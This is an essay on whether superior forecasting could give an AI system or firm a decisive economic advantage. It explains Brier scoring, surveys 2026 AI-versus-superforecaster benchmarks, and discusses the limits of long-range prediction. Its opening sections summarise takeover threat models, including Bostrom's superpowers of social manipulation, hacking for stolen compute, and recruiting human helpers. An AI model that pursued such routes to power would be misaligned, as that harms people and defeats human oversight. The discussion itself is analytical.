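# Whether Superior Prediction Confers Decisive Economic Advantage, and the Limits of Predictability

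## What would a decisive advantage from prediction be?

Superior prediction is the ability to forecast events more accurately than one's rivals. It clearly has some economic value, because a grain merchant with the best estimate of the next harvest buys and sells at better prices than merchants who guess. It is much less clear whether a person, firm or AI system that forecast far better than everyone else could turn that skill into a decisive economic advantage, meaning wealth or control of production so large that rivals acting together could not check its holder. In 2026 AI forecasters roughly matched the best human ones, so researchers can now begin to test forecasting above the human level.

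### How to score a forecast

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates by June. Such a forecast allows for either outcome, so it generally takes a long series of them to tell whether a forecaster is wrong. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities they give.

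Calibration alone is cheap. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so somebody who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and been no help to anyone choosing a day for a picnic. Brier wanted a score that also rewarded telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score does this by taking the difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), squaring it, and averaging over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The ten real forecasts scored just under 0.10, against 0.21 for the constant 30%. (Brier's original formula gives exactly double these figures for yes-or-no events, because it counts the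 "rain" and "no rain" columns separately. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which scale they are on.)

Here is a small invented example, with two forecasters and three events.

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central bank cuts rates by June | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Mayor wins re-election | Yes (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
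| Strike ends within a month | No (0) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.073** | | **0.217** |

Ben was closer to the truth than Ana on two of the three events, but his score is about three times as bad as hers because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident miss. His score is not much better than if he had given every event a 50% chance. Three events are far too few to separate skill from luck.

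Suppose an event has probability *p*, given all obtainable information, and a forecaster states *q*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the odds honestly, and claiming certainty when the outcome is uncertain makes the score worse. The weather forecasters evidently still had some of this error. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more.

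The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), stays the same whatever the forecaster does. For an event with a real 70% chance, even an ideal forecaster scores 0.21 on average. This is irreducible uncertainty, which remains for even the best forecaster given the information that can be had. We can't read it directly from a score because we can't observe *p*. When a good forecaster averages 0.10, we can't tell from the score how much of that a better forecaster could remove, and much of the disagreement about superhuman forecasting is about that amount.

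### Dominance as a relative quantity

The vocabulary for extreme power comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might follow if machines came to exceed human intelligence. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other resources sufficient for complete world domination. He was considering an AI project that pulls far ahead of its competitors, and he thought the outcome would depend mainly on the size of the gap. Competitors narrow gaps by imitating the leader, and governments can tax the leader, break it up or seize it. Bostrom compared six Cold War technology races, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years. He also thought a lead might reinforce itself if followers fell so far behind that they could no longer understand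 what they were trying to copy.

Bostrom then listed six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which an AI system might excel enough to matter strategically.

| Superpower | Skills it covers | What it could bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Greater intelligence for the system itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, reached against intelligent opposition |
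| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion | Human helpers, influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | Stolen computing power, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

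Bostrom places forecasting under the strategizing superpower and wealth under the economic productivity superpower, and he sets different thresholds for the two. An agent has the strategizing superpower if its skill is high compared with that of its strategic rivals. It has the economic one only if its capabilities substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined. A system could therefore be the best strategist on Earth by a wide margin and be nowhere near economic dominance. Bostrom thought an agent might have one superpower without the other, though his example is the reverse case, a vast collective of human-like minds that outproduced the world without being able to out-plan it.

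To meet the combined standard, a forecaster, trader or planner must be able to outweigh everyone else acting together, including governments. A very rich forecaster whose fortune a legislature could tax away or freeze does not meet it. Whether someone meets it also depends on the date. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for ruling the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. The same holds for forecasting skill, whose worth depends on how well competitors forecast. A system that falls short of the standard could still be dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) uses a lower bar, the "major strategic advantage", for a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An agent could clear that bar without being able to dominate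 anyone for long.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated how large a decisive advantage would have to be in a guest passage of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over thirteen doublings, assuming nobody else improves. He added in the comments that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. One reader objected that the team might not need half the world economy, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would succeed in taking theirs. The objection has some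 weight, because power is not exactly proportional to output, but a good forecaster has no obvious advantage in a military contest.

### Forecasting better, profiting, dominating

Arguments about all-powerful forecasters tend to conflate three claims: that a system forecasts better than others, that it profits from doing so, and that the profit leads to dominance. A system can forecast better without profiting, or profit without becoming dominant.

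Forecasters make money from an edge, the amount by which their probabilities are better than those implied by market prices or held by rivals. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 60 cents, the market in effect gives the event a 60% chance. A trader who knows that the chance is really 70% expects to make 10 cents on every contract, while a trader with a superb record who also arrives at 60% expects to make nothing. In an efficient market, where prices already reflect the available information, a given trader cannot expect to have an edge. But even a small edge can be worth a lot. By the algebra above, saying 70% instead of 60% about this event improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, which would look trivial in a tournament table, yet the same difference gives an expected return of about 17% on the money staked.

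That return is on one contract. Dominance would require a similar return on sums comparable to the whole economy, against counterparties who can stop trading and states that can change the rules. Readers in another of Grace's discussions, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), argued about this case. One worried about an AI that only traded shares and ended up with trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets for good before it let one actor become that dominant. Neither had data, but the second reader identified a real weakness in the scenario, which is that financial wealth consists of claims that other people have to keep honouring.

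Whether superior prediction confers a decisive advantage also depends on who controls it. Grace observes that copies of an AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity without amounting to a strategic advantage, because different parties might control the copies. If every fund and ministry can rent the same excellent forecaster, forecasts improve everywhere and nobody gains an edge.

In a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more general doubt about whether greater ability leads to power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a much simpler animal. Davis asked what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not control the world.

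### Trading, planning and control

Foresight can lead to power through trading or planning. A trader buys what the market has underpriced and waits. This takes only a good prediction, some capital and a willing counterparty, and the trader doesn't need to influence the event. A planner uses forecasts to decide what to do, such as where to build a factory, which drug to develop or how much steel a country should make. Planning can increase total wealth, whereas a bet on a contract like the one above only moves money from one party to another.

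Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a stated event or action occurs. The trader has to know whether a strike will end within the month, while the employer has to know whether it will end if the company offers 4% and whether it will end if the company offers 6%. Conditional forecasts are harder to check because the company can make only one final offer, so the forecast for the other offer can't be scored.

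Predicting an outcome is also different from controlling it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds but cannot delay it, while a central bank can set its interest rate without forecasting it. Bostrom tends to combine the two abilities, since by intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He grants that even a superintelligence would need some way to act on the physical world, though he thinks one compliant human helper would probably be enough. Control still depends on prediction, especially when the target is a person. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that if a machine cannot foresee how someone will respond to what it shows them, it will struggle to gain precise, long-term control over that person.

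The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case of foresight in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant, and could analyze all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Its Brier score would be zero on every question, because with complete information every *p* is 0 or 1 and the irreducible term disappears. Laplace thought human astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence. Astronomers can predict a great deal but change almost none of it, and Laplace similarly gave the demon knowledge but no property and no power to give orders.

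No real forecaster has complete information, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some think prediction has hard limits. Heninger and Johnson argue that in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, no amount of intelligence can recover the lost information. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect little gain from superhuman long-range strategy for a similar reason. A second position is that AI could still predict much better than humans. Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction can have real limits without humans being anywhere near them. A third position is that great power does not require great foresight. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes how AI systems could make up a growing share of the economy as people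 hand over control because they benefit from doing so. If that is right, an AI system could become dominant even if forecasting had stalled at the human level.

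## How accurate are the best forecasters today?

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close in accuracy to tell apart on questions that resolve within about a year. The humans were clearly ahead as recently as mid-2025. Most of the evidence comes from three public competitions, which differ considerably in what their results can prove. The practice of comparing forecasters with an elite human group dates from a research project in the early 2010s.

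### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as a country leaving the euro by a certain date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, let them revise their forecasts until each question closed, and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. As an experiment, they randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others in online teams, and gave some a short training in probabilistic reasoning.

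At the end of each year the project picked roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. As a group, their scores did not get worse the following year. This is better evidence of skill than the scores that earned them the title, because among thousands of forecasters a few will do very well by luck one year and then fall back.

Mellers and her colleagues put a number on the margin in 2015. As the Hindustan Times summarises it, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from events that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Five times the lead time is a big advantage, though not purely a measure of individual talent, since the superforecasters were also working with other superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites the project's randomized trials as evidence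 that teams consistently beat individuals. (Good Judgment is the company that grew out of the project. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with machines.)

### How an AI forecasting system works

A language model's training data end some time before the events it has to forecast, so a model that answers from memory lacks the latest news. Developers therefore run one or more models inside a program, usually called a scaffold, that has them do research first. Cassi AI, a British startup, has one of the most successful scaffolds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), Cassi's program starts by generating sub-questions and search queries. It then retrieves current documents and filters out irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models forecast from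 the rest, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs much simpler bots for comparison. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explains that these bots search the internet, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the five answers. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The best of these bots came 2nd out of 96 in a Metaculus contest in the second quarter of 2025, but fell to 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers got more out of their scaffolds.

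In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its explanation was that several things would all have to go right, and it listed the obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project that prompted the question was at least five years from selling anything, and people might not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. A system from Preseen, a rival startup, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that all three reason in similar ways, but nobody can score their forecasts before 2040.

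Machines have their clearest advantage in researching questions. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) how Preseen's agent interpreted Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer a single tournament question. More reading doesn't always help, though. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The snippets improved three models' Brier scores on finance questions but worsened all four models' scores on entertainment questions. One model correctly predicted without news whether applications to a research programme called MATS would open in March, then switched to the wrong answer after reading snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The averages are rough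 because each topic had only 25 questions, and the models, unlike current agents, could not search again when the first results were irrelevant.

Developers can also refine a bot by testing it on past events, a kind of practice people can't get because they already know the outcomes. The Hindustan Times describes how startups give a bot a snapshot of the data from some past date, have it forecast events that have since happened, change its instructions and run the same questions again. But later information can leak into these tests. Karkar and Chopra found that their search filter sometimes let through articles from after the cutoff date, and some of these in effect gave away the answer. Scores on past questions can therefore overstate a system's accuracy, so questions whose answers nobody knows yet provide better evidence.

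Even when they are no more accurate than human forecasts, machine forecasts are far cheaper and faster. According to the same newspaper, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous test with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market questions", which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and tend to be about particular events. The overall score weights the two types equally.

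In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The highest-ranking was Cassi's, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these p-values is small enough to show a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't establish parity.

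The results also varied by question type. AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and seventeen entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median. The institute considers the market result more informative, because answering dataset questions mostly requires looking up data and working out base rates, which language models do very well, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

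The comparison is weakest on the human side. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 have answered different questions. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, which on market questions means subtracting the Brier score of the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.100 for the market, a margin of 0.017. Cassi's margin on its own, later questions was 0.022. So the claim that Cassi leads depends on comparing margins over market prices from about two years apart. The same margin takes more skill now if the markets have become more accurate since 2024, and less if they have become less accurate.

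Good Judgment objected to the announcement within about a week. It argued that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and barely updated them, although discussion and updating are a large part of how superforecasters work. The complaint about the old baseline is fair, and the institute had already conceded much of it. In its caveats, the institute said that it last collected superforecaster forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. It also said that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than AI superiority. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

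The complaint that the humans worked alone is less decisive, because part of the design favours them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) pointed out that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. Cassi's system reduces this disadvantage for the AI, though, by combining several models. Nobody knows how much better the 2024 group would have done if its members had spent a few weeks debating and revising their forecasts.

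Good Judgment also thinks the questions suit machines too well. It says a sports database or climate record can settle even some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. This difference limits how far ForecastBench's results generalize, but it doesn't show that machines are worse at the questions clients ask. The company says language models have fallen short in its client work, but it describes that experience as a small sample.

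Another problem is that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes superforecasters who raised this concern in a survey.

### Copying the market price

The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be largely copying market prices on market questions. ForecastBench gives them the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment pointed to the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in step with the prices. A system that repeats the market price can look like an excellent forecaster because market prices are good forecasts, but it could not make money by trading against that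 market.

GPT-4.5 was an early-2025 model, so the correlation is not direct evidence about Cassi. Dominus tested the newer entries on 423,396 resolved forecasts, as of 11 August 2026. Of the 527 entries with enough market questions to judge, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. That price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had received, so the test was slightly harder than a comparison with the price they could have copied. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who simply submitted the older price.

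In its baseline runs, the institute gives plain language models the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| Plain language models without the price | 51.5 |
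| Plain language models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the plain models did barely better than a coin flip. With it they improved enormously, and would have improved further by not thinking about the question at all. (Index values from different dates are not comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters 80.3 in the spring. Dominus traces their drop since then to a change in the reference value for the scale, as their forecasts never changed.)

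Cassi and the superforecasters are the exceptions. Both beat the market price on a test without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair here because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the point of comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score and the two analyses share many questions. Still, copying prices is a poor explanation of Cassi's result in particular, because a system that only copied them would not be expected to beat them by that much. The superforecasters also had access to the prices, and some wrote in their rationales that they had relied on them.

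A more direct test would measure how much information a forecast adds to the market price. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, finds one such measure too noisy to rank individual systems. The measure's rankings had a reliability of only 0.22 when re-estimated on random halves of the questions, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score, so it can't show how much Cassi adds.

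Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper's AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its explanations listed market trackers as its starting point. Superforecasters had beaten the market. In September 2025, for instance, they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. But the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, and moving from 93% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score on that question by just 0.005.

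A forecaster's margin over the market matters more for profit than its ranking. Cassi's margin of 0.022 is about twice the gain in the earlier example, where a trader correctly estimates a 70% chance when the price implies 60%. It would be a substantial edge if it were available everywhere for real money, but ForecastBench's platforms include Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where they don't trade at all. About half the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so there was little left to predict.

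### FutureEval

FutureEval, the Metaculus series of contests for bots, avoids several of these problems. Metaculus picks ten Pro Forecasters for their track records and has them answer a random sample of the bots' questions in the same season. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions used to compare the two sides. It then combined each side's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

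The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. Zero is a tie, and negative scores favour the Pros. If the Pros give 70% to something that happens, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
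| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

For the first four seasons, the bots made no visible progress against the Pros. Then almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026. When Good Judgment published its objections in July, it cited Metaculus's reports that Pros were beating the bots by a large margin. That was true of the results published by then, but Metaculus did not publish the spring results until September.

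*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat the bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The result doesn't establish that they are equally good, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and the data would also fit a real lead of several points for either side. On an event to which the Pros gave 70%, a six-point lead for them would mean that the bots typically said about 66%. A season of about a hundred questions can't detect differences of that size, which can be worth money.

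Averages can also hide differences between the Pros and the bots. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often bigger. When forecasters were ranked individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot that season, but only four did in summer. The bot team's score also depended on choosing good bots. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Combining forecasts cancels out individual mistakes only if most of the forecasters are good.

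FutureEval is the fairest of the three contests for comparing humans and machines, because current forecasters of both kinds answer the same questions at about the same time. It is also small and short-range, with all the spring questions resolving between January and May.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants that ended in September. No AI had won the Cup before. In the spring, humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. Partway through the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten.

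Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars, by his own estimate. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If a hobbyist can build a forecaster this good on that budget, it will be hard for anyone to keep this level of skill to themselves.

The Cup is a much weaker measurement than FutureEval. It has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so some of the top places will be due to luck. One of Preseen's bots finished in the top ten in spring but stood 40th partway through the summer. The Cup also rewards entrants for how long they stay close to the right answer, which may help a bot that can check every question every day, however good its judgment is. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. De Neufville calls results like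 these closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Still, he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

De Neufville adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Human scores in a 2026 contest therefore partly reflect help from AI, so a tie with these forecasters is a somewhat better result for the AI systems than it looks.

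### Conditional questions

All three contests mostly ask whether something will happen, but a planner needs conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. The experts were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* (2026) reports that Cassi disagrees. The company is fairly confident in its conditional forecasts and says it already sells them to institutions.

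## How does accuracy fall for distant or unprecedented events?

Nearly all the contest questions on which AI systems have matched the best humans resolve within a year. Planners and long-term investors also care about more distant events, some of which have no precedent. Forecasts become less accurate at longer range, but how quickly depends heavily on the subject. Experts have made good 25-year forecasts of a few slow-moving developments, while economists usually fail to predict a recession one year ahead.

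### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about two decades of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock asked them for probabilities, mostly for events in the next one, three or five years. They typically estimated how likely some quantity was to stay about the same, go up or go down. The experts answered questions inside and outside their fields, and Tetlock compared their forecasts with simple rules, such as using each outcome's historical frequency as its probability.

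The experts in these comparisons beat chance, but their accuracy fell as events became more distant. In their own fields they struggled to beat outsiders, and they had trouble beating historical frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Reviewers often concluded that experts did no better than chance, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

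Tetlock and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. The 2005 book had no data bearing directly on longer forecasts, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, so it does not establish five years as the prediction horizon for world affairs, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. The book also found that the decline varied by region, period and type of question, so a single horizon would be misleading.

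Better forecasters can stay accurate further ahead. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters did as well at 300 days as regular forecasters did at 60. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a more modest finding, that superforecasters at 300 days were more accurate than regular forecasters at 100. The two are compatible, since regular forecasters should normally be more accurate at 60 days than at 100.

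We can't tell from either comparison how much skill helps over several years, because most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. If skill multiplies the forecasting range by five, superforecasters would be as accurate 25 years ahead as regular forecasters are five years ahead. If it adds 240 days, they would match that accuracy only up to a little under six years ahead.

### Forecasts over 25 years

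Tetlock also ran a small side study in 1988 and 1997, which he and his colleagues could not fully score until 2022. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them correctly.

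The table shows Tetlock and colleagues' Brier scores for the forecasters and for two simple rules. The first rule gives every event a probability of zero. The second gives every event a probability equal to the frequency of such events over the period. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance. All the scores look good because the events were rare.

| Subject and range | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
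| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was half that of the frequency rule. On borders, both groups beat the rule by only about 12% at 25 years, and expertise made no difference.

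*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers' reply to commentators, measures how well the forecasters ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

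Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on places as different as Sri Lanka and Quebec. Averaged over both years, the experts' 25-year forecasts were 71% for Pakistan, 72% for North Korea and 75% for India, and all three countries later tested weapons. Non-experts gave each of them between 51% and 54%. The experts gave Iran 52%, slightly more than the non-experts did, but Iran had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022.

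This evidence is thin. The 1988 group had only four nuclear experts and the 1997 group had eleven, and they spent about a minute on each country. The main statistical test treats each pairing of country and time range as a separate observation, for a total of 126, but the ten in which a country went nuclear all come from the same three countries. Sceptics can also object that Tetlock picked easy questions and a calm period, which he and his colleagues largely concede. Still, the study counts against the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless.

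The forecasters also made a mistake that should be easy to correct. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this rule implies. An AI forecaster can do this calculation, but it would still have to judge whether the risk stays constant.

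Better evidence is scarce because few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that anyone can score. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, notes that old forecasts rarely come with probabilities and that there is usually no baseline to compare them with. One of his examples is a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Its accuracy is less impressive because most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born in 1980.

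AI systems have no comparable record in long-range forecasting. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge when predicting years ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Competent AI forecasters haven't been around long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

### Recessions

Recessions are much harder to forecast, even at short range. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, 2018) examines 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the average private-sector forecast predicted only five of them. Forecasters underestimated how severe the recessions would be until the recession year was almost over, and official forecasts were no better than private ones.

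The figure of five out of 153 makes economists look somewhat worse at forecasting than they are. It comes from forecasts of growth, which count as predicting a recession only if they are below zero. Recessions in this sample happened in roughly one year out of ten per country. An economist who raised their estimate of the chance of a recession to 35% might well still forecast positive growth, which would count as a miss. Central banks may also prevent some of the recessions they foresee, so those that happen are mostly ones they didn't foresee. But neither point explains why forecasts were still too optimistic late in the recession year.

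### Popper's argument about new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history is unpredictable to the extent that it depends on new knowledge, which is a separate problem from distance. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its future. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper also argued that no calculating machine could scientifically predict its own future results. He did not rule out all social prediction, and thought that economists, for instance, could still predict what would happen under given conditions.

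The argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but most forecasts don't need the content. A person can say that mathematicians will probably prove a theorem by 2030 without knowing how the proof will go. A forecaster can also predict other people's discoveries without predicting its own. A laboratory that has secretly solved a problem can make a good guess at what its rivals will find next year, although that advantage comes more from research than from forecasting.

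Popper's argument therefore leaves open how well people can predict the speed of discovery. AI progress is a useful test because many people have made numerical forecasts of it.

### Forecasts of AI progress

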